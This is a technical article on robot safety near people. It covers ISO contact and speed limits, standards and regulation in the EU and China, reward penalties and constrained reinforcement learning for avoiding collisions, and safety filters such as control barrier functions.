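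A heavier robot, such as a 100 kg mobile base, that pins someone's chest against a wall at 0.25 metres per second delivers 3.1 joules, almost twice the limit for blunt contact. It would have to move at no more than 0.18 metres per second to stay within that limit. Thumm and colleagues cite measurements in which heavy robots exceeded the force limits at the reduced speed, and they point out that even a light robot can injure someone at that speed with a sharp tool. They conclude that the rule does not guarantee safety for every collaborative robot.

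In the workbench simulation, an arm limited to 0.25 metres per second completed 38.5% of the motion it completed without the limit. This limit slows the robot even when it carries a soft sponge and nobody is near, but still allows too much speed when it carries a knife.

Engineers have also criticised the way the standard estimates a robot's mass. Under ISO/TS 15066, the robot's mass is half that of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying. But effective mass depends on the arm's pose and on the direction of the blow. Benzi and colleagues give it as

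$$m_{\text{app}} = \left(\mathbf{n}^{T}\,\Lambda^{-1}\,\mathbf{n}\right)^{-1}$$

where **n** is the direction of contact and the matrix Λ⁻¹ describes how readily the contact point gives way to a push in each direction. If it gives way easily, the effective mass is small.

Benzi and colleagues conclude that the standard's estimate of effective mass is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. For example, the standard would count an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper as 10 kg. If the arm's true effective mass were 4.261 kg, the estimate would cut its speed limit near a clamped hand from 0.48 to 0.31 metres per second. But the effective mass can also rise far above the estimate when an arm is almost straight and pushes along its own length, because its joints hardly give way. Thumm and colleagues cite tests by Kirschner and colleagues, who found the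 estimate incorrect and recommended calculating the effective mass instead.

That calculation requires an accurate model of how mass is distributed along the arm, which engineers do not always have. Benzi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the robot a fixed supply of energy, called an energy tank. When the motors speed the arm up, the controller takes the energy from the tank, and when they slow it down, the energy returns. If a command needs more energy than the tank holds, the controller scales the command down. As long as nothing pushes the arm, its kinetic energy cannot exceed the chosen limit, whatever its mass. If somebody shoves the arm, the shove adds energy, so the controller adds damping to absorb the excess. Benzi and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

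Limits that vary by body part are difficult to apply in practice because the robot has to identify which part it is about to touch. Thumm and colleagues, who built a shield that enforces the limits in the table, tracked people with a motion-capture system. A robot without such information has to keep to the worst-case limit. For the arm in the example, that is 0.23 metres per second if all its surfaces are blunt, and 0.10 if it might trap someone under an edge.

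### Which standard covers which robot

Several ISO documents cover robots near people, and the one with the contact limits is not the one for homes.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people | Current until the revision replaces it |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft, still unpublished in September 2026 |
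| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | People and industrial robots in a shared workspace, with contact limits | ISO 10218:2025 now includes requirements for such applications |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft in April 2026 |

In the first edition of the service robot standard, ISO (2014) stated that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from collisions. The 2016 contact limits partly filled that gap, but only for workplaces. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of the new industrial standard that covers the robot itself, excludes places open to the public, to people of all ages or to adults who are not there for work. It gives service robots and consumer products as examples. A designer who uses the industrial contact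 limits for a kitchen robot therefore applies them to people the standard does not cover.

The revision of ISO 13482 is partly a response to experience. *ISO/PWI 13482*, the project notice from the British standards body BSI, explains that few service robots were in use in 2014, so the first edition paid too little attention to the differences between types. Some of its requirements also did not reflect what the available robot parts could do, and the new edition is meant to be more realistic about this. That could make compliance practical for more manufacturers, but requirements that match the parts on the market may not be strict enough to protect people near the robot.

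The 2024 draft adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and drops the clauses on robots that carry people. It also excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that other standards cover, so a robot vacuum cleaner and a robot that fetches tea in the same kitchen may have to meet different rules. One clause deals with autonomous decisions and another with whether people notice the robot. For each, the designer should first make the robot inherently safe, then add safeguards, inform the user, and verify the result, in that order.

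The standard that applies to a robot depends on its use, not its appearance, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a compliance guide for the trade publication Robot Magazine. The same humanoid could fall under one standard on a production line and another in a hotel. The guide examined five ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots, including one for machines that have to balance, but none had been published.

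### What a safety component has to prove

A rule such as "stop if a person comes within 1.1 metres" protects nobody if the sensor fails or the computer freezes. **Functional safety** is the branch of engineering that deals with such failures. The ISO draft adopts the approach of two standards for machine control systems, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, and has a binding annex on how well each safety function must perform.

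Designers first estimate the risk that a safety function has to reduce, based on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The estimate determines how reliable the function must be. ISO 13849 grades reliability in performance levels from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels. Performance level d, for example, corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

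To claim such a level, a manufacturer needs evidence about both part failures and design mistakes. For part failures, engineers work out how often each part wears out or breaks, add a second channel if one failure would be too dangerous, and build in self-tests that stop the robot when the channels disagree. For design mistakes, they write down exactly what the function must do, trace every part of the design back to that description, and test the design against it.

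Nobody can write an exact description of every image that contains a person, so engineers train a neural network on examples to detect people in camera images. As a result, they can't check a particular line of the program to see how it handles a child crouching under a table. The network can also fail while every part of the computer works perfectly. A self-test would find nothing wrong, and a second copy of the same network would make the same mistake.

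A manufacturer relying on testing alone needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. One robot running non-stop would take more than 340 years. A fleet of a thousand could do it in about four months, but only if the tests resembled the homes where the robots would later work. The manufacturer would have to restart the count each time it retrained the network.

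Accuracy figures for networks are also hard to compare with these levels. If a detector checks ten images a second and recognizes a person in 99.9% of the images that contain one, it will miss someone who stays in view in 36 images an hour on average. Isolated misses rarely matter, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. It is dangerous when the network misses a person in an unusual posture in every image, and average accuracy does not show how often this happens.

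Designers can instead leave the safety function to a simpler, separately certified sensor and use the network only for the task. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, June 2026) reports on an ultrasonic sensor of this kind. But a sensor that only measures distance cannot distinguish a face from a chair back, so the robot has to stay away from both or treat every contact as if it were with a face.

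### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. It entered into force in July 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Prévenir les risques liés aux machines* (2025), a presentation by INRS, the French institute for safety at work. The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act, but according to Le Fil Robotique, this does not delay the Machinery Regulation.

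The regulation adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for systems whose behaviour evolves by itself, a category that INRS equates with artificial intelligence. The trade magazine The Agility Effect gives the example of a safety function that uses AI to recognise people. A manufacturer that uses a neural network for this purpose will therefore face legal requirements as well as the technical difficulties.

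The regulation sets out what a machine must achieve, and manufacturers usually rely on standards to show that they have done so. Standards are formally voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove compliance in another way, but this takes more work and leaves more room for dispute. The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026) nevertheless describes ISO 10218:2025 as becoming mandatory for products with the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. The draft of the new ISO edition for service robots has an annex that matches its clauses to the new regulation, but it was still awaiting final approval in September 2026, four months before the regulation was due to apply.

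China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an explanatory article in the newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报), gives a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. The article also calls this speed a red line, although it is only a recommendation. A 60 kg humanoid walking at 0.5 metres per second has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, more than four times the blunt-impact limit for a chest against a wall. The lower speed gives the robot and the person more time to avoid each other, but it does not make a collision harmless.

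Most of the other figures in the article measure how well a robot performs. A robot should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, walk at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground, and update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second. The standard for planning requires at least 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control, calls the figures minimums. A minimum of 95% may be reasonable for finding the right cup, but functional safety requires far higher reliability for finding a person.

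Binding rules may follow in China, where the industry ministry announced plans on 2 December 2026 for nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety, with public comments open from 3 to 9 December. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, gives the most detail on the proposed standard for ethical design. That standard would require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots, ask before intimate physical contact, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. The ministry has only proposed writing these standards, and has not announced any limits on force or speed with them. They are part of a larger programme, proposed in August, to write at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

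### Testing the robot and the person together

Limits on speed, distance and energy describe the robot at one moment. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that this leaves out the hardest part of safety in a home. Lee explains that the robot changes what a person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot detects and does next. A robot that passes every test when tested alone could still cause an accident this way. For example, someone with a walking frame might fall while stepping back to let the robot pass.

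Lee acknowledges that the service robot standard covers risk assessment and that related guidance mentions unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions. But Lee objects that the revision has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise between robot and user. It also has no means of enforcement, although ISO standards generally don't, and governments have to enforce them. The missing tests are the more serious gap. The draft has a heading for verifying autonomous decisions, but a manufacturer needs to know which people to include in the test, how they should behave and what result counts as a failure.

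The Kyushu University robot that cut in front of people had trained with simulated pedestrians who made room for it. A test with equally cooperative people could have missed the problem. A better test would include people who do not give way, who stop suddenly or who cannot step aside.

Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal. Older adults are among the main intended users of care robots, but the groups that write the standard do not systematically include them. A designer who assumes an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second, or uses a pain limit from workplace standards, is making a decision about how fast people move or how much contact they can bear. Lee worries that these assumptions will become much harder to change once manufacturers have built them into products.

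## Can a robot learn to keep the rules through rewards and constraints alone?

Once someone has chosen a limit on distance or force, designers can try to train the policy to respect it. The simplest way is to penalise collisions in the reward, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

### How many points is a collision worth?

Suppose a robot earns R points for a delivery and nothing for standing still, and loses P points if it hits someone on the way. If later rewards count in full, moving scores better than standing still as long as the chance of a collision per delivery is below

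$$q = \frac{R}{R+P}$$

If a robot earns R = 10 for each delivery without a collision and loses P = 100 for each delivery with one, its break-even collision rate q is one in eleven deliveries. A robot that hits someone on every twelfth delivery therefore scores higher than one that never moves. Lowering the break-even rate to one collision in a million deliveries requires a P of about ten million.

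*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this kind of check to reward formulas from published research on self-driving cars. Nine of the formulas could be checked this way, and seven of those gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. Even the strictest of the nine scored driving above parking for a car that crashed, by a rough estimate, 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. The eight research groups that described their design process had all adjusted the points by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

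A very large penalty creates the opposite problem. Early in training the robot collides constantly, so the quickest way for it to improve its score is to stop moving. It then never gathers the experience it needs to find a safe route. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) warns of this effect in dense crowds. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), simulated walkers reached their goals most reliably with a penalty of about 0.05, and did worse with larger or smaller ones. That value applies only to the study's own reward formula, so designers using a different formula have to search again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves.

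Even a small penalty can reduce collisions. In *The One RING* (2024), an indoor navigation policy's collision rate fell from 7.77% to 4.03% when its designers added a penalty of 0.1, but about 39% of its runs still included a collision.

### Why a collision penalty leaves no margin

A collision penalty is zero until contact, so a robot that passes one millimetre from a person loses no more points than one that passes at half a metre. If each step also carries a small penalty, the closer route scores higher because it is shorter.

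Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested the consequences with a simulated arm that had to reach a target without touching two pillars. The policy received no information about the pillars, so it could only learn from experience where they usually stood. Hao trained it with pillars of 3 cm radius and then tested it with thicker ones. One version also had a cost for coming within 8 cm of a pillar:

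$$\left(\frac{8-d}{8}\right)^2$$

where d is the distance to the pillar's surface in centimetres. The cost is 1 at the surface, a quarter at 4 cm and zero from 8 cm outwards.

| Reward | Average closest approach in training conditions | Reached target without collision, 3 cm radius | 4 cm radius | 5.5 cm radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
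| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Penalty of 0.2 plus proximity cost | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 cut collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% of runs to 1.0%. But the same policies mostly failed with the thickest pillars, which a test using only the original ones would have missed. The proximity cost worked far better, although it made the path about 19% longer. The buffer it gave the arm didn't widen for larger obstacles, so each extra centimetre of pillar reduced the clearance by a centimetre.

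Hao retrained the policy with the small penalty, adding the positions and sizes of the pillars to its inputs. This made no measurable difference, and the policy still collided in 83% of runs with the thickest pillars. Hao suspects that the penalty was too small to make a detour worthwhile, but did not test this. Similarly, a service robot that learned to pass adults who keep their arms at their sides might clip someone carrying a tray, even with the tray in full view of its cameras.

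### From a price to a limit

In constrained RL, designers set a limit d on the safety cost instead of deciding how many points a collision is worth. With a reward r and a cost c at each step, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

The cost might be 1 for each contact with a person and 0 otherwise. The limit d is then the highest average number of contacts per run that the designers accept.

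In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this approach for a robot that follows one person through a crowd. The robot has to stay close to that person without intruding on anyone else's space. With a single reward, the designers would have to decide how to weigh a metre of closeness against an intrusion, then train a policy to see what behaviour results. With a limit, they can specify directly how much intrusion is tolerable. Gong and colleagues measure intrusion into zones around each person's current position and next few predicted positions, and they enlarge the zones around the predicted positions when recent predictions have been poor.

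To find such a policy they use the Lagrangian method, which is easy to add to existing RL algorithms. It turns the limit back into a penalty, but adjusts the size of the penalty during training:

1. The robot makes a batch of runs with its current policy, and the program calculates the average cost, Ĵ.
2. The program updates the multiplier λ, which acts as the current price of one unit of cost. The constant η sets how fast it changes:

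$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J} - d)\right)$$

3. For each action, the program estimates how much more reward (A_r) and how much more cost (A_c) followed than is usual in that situation, and combines the two:

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}$$

4. It makes actions with a high A more likely, and the next batch begins.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 contacts per task and an early policy averages 0.05. With η = 10, λ rises by 0.4 after each batch, which increases the penalty for contact. If the average later drops to 0.004, λ falls by 0.06 per batch, and riskier actions become worthwhile again. The method pushes the policy towards the limit from both sides. Once λ reaches zero, the policy gets no benefit in training from reducing contacts further.

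The multiplier λ can only react after the costs have come in. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if λ reacts too slowly, the policy keeps breaking the limit. Since λ adds up past errors, it can also stay high after the policy has become safe, which makes the robot too cautious until λ comes down. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these swings as a widely recognised problem and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and acts at once. A remedy from 2020 makes λ respond to the size and trend of the current error as well as to the accumulated total.

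The starting value of λ can matter too. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, starting values between 4 and 6 made the cars follow their route less well without making them much safer. The researchers trained each model with only one random seed, so part of this effect may be due to chance.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method that Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the policy in small steps. It chooses each step so that the policy is predicted to stay within the safety limit, instead of slowly adjusting a penalty weight. Because the prediction is approximate, the policy can still slightly exceed the limit.

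### What an average limit allows

Under a limit of 0.01 contacts per task, a robot that does 50 tasks a day can touch someone every two days on average, or about 180 times a year, and still comply. If each contact adds 1 to the total, brushing a sleeve counts as much as hitting a face.

Designers could instead limit the average force per task, but then gentle runs offset violent ones. An average of 1 newton per task permits a 500-newton blow once in 500 tasks, which is every ten days for this robot.

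The average also covers all the people and situations the robot meets. Suppose a child is in the room during one task in twenty, and every contact happens during those tasks. The average is still 0.01, but the robot hits the child in one in five of the tasks where the child is present.

Setting d to zero doesn't solve this, because the training program has to estimate the cost from a limited number of runs. If the true rate is one contact in 10,000 tasks, a batch of 1,000 will usually contain none. The program then measures a cost of zero and makes no correction.

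### Limiting the chance of a bad run

A **chance constraint** limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a run. If C is the set of safe states and δ is the accepted probability of a violation, the policy has to satisfy

$$P\left(s_t \in C \text{ at every step } t \text{ of the run}\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

This constraint suits robots better than an average in one respect, because a long stretch of good behaviour cannot offset a bad moment in the same run. But with δ = 0.01 and 50 independent tasks a day, a robot that violates the rules as often as the constraint allows gets through a whole day without a violation only about 61% of the time. The constraint also doesn't limit how severe a violation is, or how many more follow the first in the same run.

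In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) aimed to satisfy chance constraints, which limit the probability of a safety violation, on two robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone about 10 cm across. They accepted violations in up to 10% of the G1's ten-second runs and 5% of the drone's. While walking, the G1 had to keep its body at least 67 cm above the ground, limit its tilt and keep its balance over its feet. While squatting, it had to keep its body above 40 cm. The drone had to stay 10 cm away from obstacles and the edge of its arena.

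Training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because each run gives only one yes-or-no result. Mestres and colleagues therefore gave every step a penalty. In the basic version, an unsafe step adds almost 1 to the run's total and a safe step subtracts 0.0002. A ten-second run of the G1 has 500 steps, so a fully safe run totals −0.1. If the total averages zero or less, runs contain at most 0.1 unsafe steps on average. A bad run contains at least one unsafe step, so at most one run in ten can be bad.

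That argument holds if every step counts equally. In the experiments, later steps counted less, with a discount factor of 0.99, because this worked better in practice. For runs of 500 steps, the paper's formula then gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a bad run, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they measured, and that the experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

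In this method, each round of training begins with an ordinary RL update. If the update's estimated effect on the safety cost fails a test, the program replaces the update with the nearest one that passes. The test applies to policy changes during training, not to the robot's later actions.

In simulation, the method led to far fewer violations than ordinary RL, and the walking robot earned about the same reward in the end. For squatting, the method was safer than the Lagrangian method at a very similar reward, and it was safer and earned more reward than CPO. An ordinary penalty with the right weight did about as well as the new method, but that weight depended heavily on the task and nobody could know it in advance. For the drone, larger penalties made training unstable.

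The squatting policy took about 590 million simulated steps, equivalent to more than four months of continuous operation on a real G1. Mestres and colleagues then ran the trained policies on the physical robots without further training. The drone dodged two approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The researchers do not report how many physical trials they ran, so the measured violation rates all come from simulation. Those rates also depend on the mix of situations in the simulator. A humanoid with the same policy could violate its limits more often in a real home if it encounters more rugs or is shoved more often there.

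### Taking a screw from someone's palm

Neither of those robots had to touch anyone. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained an arm to pick small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open hand, where some contact is hard to avoid. They set the limit at 50 newtons and put it into the reward instead of using constrained RL. Leaving aside smaller terms for smooth and gradual movement, a grasp that presses on the hand with a force of F newtons earns

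$$500 + 2\,(50 - F)$$

A gentle grasp at 5 newtons earns 590 points. A grasp at 100 newtons, twice the limit, still earns 400, and the score becomes negative only above 300 newtons. The formula adds no extra penalty when the force passes the 50-newton limit. It rewards lighter grasps, but a painful grasp still scores far higher than no grasp at all.

In simulation, this was still enough to make violations rare. A policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded the limit in 52% of runs. Adding a force term to the reward reduced this to 13%. With a heavier force term and added terms for smooth and gradual movement, it fell to 0.2%, and the arm succeeded in about 87% of runs. Without the movement terms, the heavier force term made the arm too cautious.

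Mulkana and colleagues also compared their policy with constrained RL. CPO succeeded in 33% of runs and broke the force limit in 2.4%. A Lagrangian method matched their policy's 0.2% violation rate but succeeded in only 56% of runs. This doesn't show that penalties are better in general. Mulkana and colleagues had chosen the best of five versions of their reward, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* points out that tuning a reward this way favours the algorithm used during the tuning.

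In the physical tests, twelve healthy volunteers took part in 360 handovers, with five objects in two positions and three attempts at each combination. The force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 newtons in 95% of them.

But a safety filter also controlled the arm, capping its kinetic energy at 0.3 joules. With the filter's assumed moving mass of 0.93 kg, that cap gives a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Mulkana and colleagues added the filter because they had found in simulation that the policy could not guarantee safety when its actions varied randomly. The volunteers had been told to be careful, and some moved their hand slightly to help the gripper. In a separate test, the arm came within a centimetre of its target in only half of 30 reaches. The policy, the filter and the volunteers' caution together produced the low forces, and the trials don't show how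 much each contributed.

Other tests with people have the same limitation. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) describes a robot that pulled sleeves onto volunteers' moving arms. Its learned policy took force into account, but the robot's arm also ran under impedance control, which makes it give way like a spring when pushed. *SoNIC* (2024) tested a constrained RL policy on real robots among pedestrians, with basic clipping and smoothing added.

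### Breaking a limit in order to learn it

The best reason to rely on training is that some hazards, such as physical contact, are too complicated to model exactly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the equations of motion change abruptly as a robot goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking and sliding, so a single safety proof often fails to cover every phase. For training, designers only need to measure the force after it occurs and add it to the reward or the cost, without an equation for how a sleeve will bunch up around an elbow.

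Training can also leave other safeguards, such as filters, with less to correct, for example if the policy already slows down near a hand. Less filtering can also help the robot do its task. Mulkana and colleagues attribute part of their arm's inaccuracy to the filter, which suppressed small adjustments close to the target.

A policy trained with rewards and constraints usually has to exceed a limit before it can learn that doing so is penalized. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the usual constrained methods ensure safety only at the end of training and may exceed the limit before then.

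Vignola and colleagues developed a method that aims to stay within the limit in every training run. It keeps several models of how the robot might move, all consistent with the data so far. The program accepts a new policy only if the predicted cost is below the limit by some margin in every model. As data accumulate, the models' predictions become more similar and the robot can try more.

They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. Over three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

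Vignola and colleagues state that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge, and their theory requires at least one policy that is safe under every model the designers consider possible. For the race-car test, they used recordings of earlier real drives. For a robot among people, somebody would first have to collect such recordings safely. The limit also still applies to an average. In the race-car test, this was the average energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so the car could hit them now and then and stay within the limit.

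## How does a safety filter correct an action before the robot moves?

A policy trained to stay within a limit can still output a dangerous action. When it does, a safety filter usually replaces that action with the closest permitted one.

### The closest permitted action

The filter finds this action by solving a small optimisation problem at every control step. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *CN-CBF*, use the standard form for a delivery robot:

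$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u \rVert^{2} \quad \text{subject to the safety condition}$$

Here u_policy is the proposed action, u is any action the motors can carry out, and u* is the action the filter sends. Suppose a base that can drive in any direction is about to move forward at 1 metre per second and sideways at 0.3, but the safety condition limits forward speed to 0.5. The closest permitted action is 0.5 forward and 0.3 sideways, so the filter reduces the forward speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

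If the safety condition is linear in the action, the filter can compute the correction by solving a quadratic program (QP), which computers do very quickly. In *CN-CBF*, the filter ran 250 times a second and corrected commands from a planner that ran 20 times a second and ignored pedestrians. The filter doesn't need information about how the planner or policy chose an action, so it can correct the actions of a neural network that nobody can inspect. Engineers can also change a limit without retraining the network.

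### How fast the robot may approach the edge

The difficult part is the safety condition. Many filters base it on a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is non-negative on a set of safe states. For a robot near a wall, h might be the distance to the wall. For the energy limit on a blunt contact with a hand, it could be 0.49 − ½mv², which is positive as long as the arm has less than 0.49 joules. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

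$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. In words, h may shrink while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

The simplest choice is α(h) = kh. If h is the distance to a wall in metres and k is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is a metre away, but at only 0.5 metres per second when it is 25 cm away. The distance can never fall below the curve h(0)e^(−kt), which approaches zero without reaching it. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore stays there, a property called **forward invariance**.

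### A robot driving at a wall

That example works only if the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot moving at speed v and braking at a rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second.

A rule that only requires some distance from the wall would accept a robot that is 25 cm away and moving toward it at 2 metres per second, even though that robot would hit the wall at about 1.7 metres per second under full braking. Using the distance d as h does not help, because the rate of change of d is −v, where v is the current speed. The motor command sets the acceleration, so at that instant no command can change whether the condition holds.

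The remedy is to subtract the braking distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right)$$

where u is the acceleration towards the wall. Full braking means u = −a, which makes the rate of change exactly zero. Every state with h ≥ 0 therefore has at least one permitted action, and the robot can always stop in time. Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

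$$u \le a\left(\frac{k\,h}{v} - 1\right)$$

For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a = 2 and k = 2, it works out as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.75 m | Speeding up at no more than 1 m/s² |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m | Keeping the same speed |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 0.25 m | 0 | Only full braking, at 2 m/s² |

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, measured how much momentum matters by simulating a disc-shaped robot among ten round obstacles. The simplest rule only required the robot's predicted position 0.02 seconds later to be free of obstacles. Under this rule, a robot that could set its velocity instantly had no collisions in 100 trials, but a robot with momentum collided in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on its top speed. At 3 metres per second, the robot with momentum needed 90 cm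 to stop, but the rule only covered the next 6 cm of its travel.

Kim then gave the robot with momentum a CBF filter that took speed into account, and varied α. With the two gentlest settings, the robot had no collisions at any top speed. The most aggressive setting let it approach obstacles fast and brake too late, and it collided in 50% to 82% of trials. However, a gentle α makes the robot slow down long before it needs to.

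### Reshaping the action instead of correcting it

A filter corrects an action after the policy has chosen it. ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold) instead changes how the policy's outputs translate into motion, so that the closer the robot is to a limit, the less a given output moves it toward that limit. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), the method's developers compare this to a point moving on a sphere. The point stays on the surface if its velocity is always tangent to it.

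To obtain such a surface, the method turns each limit into an equation. For a wall, it introduces a slack variable μ and requires

$$-d + \mu = 0$$

so that μ always equals the remaining distance. All the combinations of position and slack that satisfy the equation form the **constraint manifold**. Moving along it, the robot can approach the wall only by using up slack, and the method makes slack harder to use as it runs out. For a robot with direct control of its velocity and a single wall, one version of the method from Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, reduces to

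$$v = \frac{\beta d}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2 d^2}}\; v_{\text{policy}}$$

where β sets how close to the wall the effect begins. With β = 4 per metre, the robot moves at 97% of the requested speed when it is a metre from the wall, 71% at 25 cm and 20% at 5 cm. At the wall it doesn't move towards it at all. The policy can send any output, even a random one during exploration, and the program doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem.

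*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to wheeled robots and moving obstacles, and tested it near a person. A neural network estimated the distance from points on the robot's arm to the surface of the person's body in its current posture. The robot, a TIAGo++, had to carry a cup to a target while the person, told to ignore it, looked at a phone and reached for an object. In 25 trials the robot never touched the person, and its closest approach averaged 18.5 cm. It delivered the cup without spilling in 96% of trials, although the cup held sugar instead of water.

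Liu and colleagues report 100% safety from 25 trials without a collision, but that result rules out only collision rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. The robot also received the person's exact position from a motion-capture system, and the researchers say the method requires perfect perception and very accurate motor control. They had trained the policy in simulation with a recording of someone moving near a table. Training runs of 2 million steps averaged about nine collisions each, even with the method active throughout.

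The constraint holds only from one step to the next. The Robohub article gives the example of an animal that avoids each predator at every moment but still ends up trapped by the group.

### What later versions changed

The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues accounts for momentum by adding speed to the constraint. It shows that a constraint on position alone fails for a robot controlled by acceleration, for the same reason as at the wall. The researchers also prove that a known bound on errors in the robot's model gives a known bound on the resulting constraint violations.

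This version was reliable enough for a real arm to keep learning. The arm had learned in simulation to score at air hockey 87% of the time, but it scored only 12% of the time on the real table. After 3,000 practice shots in about 24 hours, it scored 71% of the time. The constraints kept the arm within its joint limits and off the table, and the largest violation in the evaluations was close to zero.

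In a simulated version of the task, violations became more common when the safety layer's model overestimated the joints' top speed, because the layer then commanded speeds that the motors could not deliver. Underestimating the top speed was generally safer but made the arm play worse. Even with the correct value, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation, mainly because the controller ran only 50 times a second and did not follow its commands perfectly.

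*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the trapped-animal problem. The program learns to estimate how much the robot will violate safety limits in the long run from each state, then uses a pessimistic version of that estimate as the constraint. This could capture dangers that no engineer specified. But the program learns from violations, so the robot has to commit some first. The researchers store these violations in a separate memory so that the program doesn't lose what it learned from them as the robot becomes safer.

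In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), Tölle, Gruner and colleagues placed a safety layer after π0, a large pretrained policy that follows written instructions. On its own, π0 often drove a real arm into the table or knocked over obstacles while picking up fruit and balls. With the layer added, the arm stayed within its constraints, and the average task time rose from 23 to 25 seconds. The success rate dropped slightly in two of the three tasks and rose in the easiest, where avoiding the table also gave the arm a better grip. The researchers manually marked the obstacles with boxes, and the constraints covered only the robot, its workspace and objects, not people.

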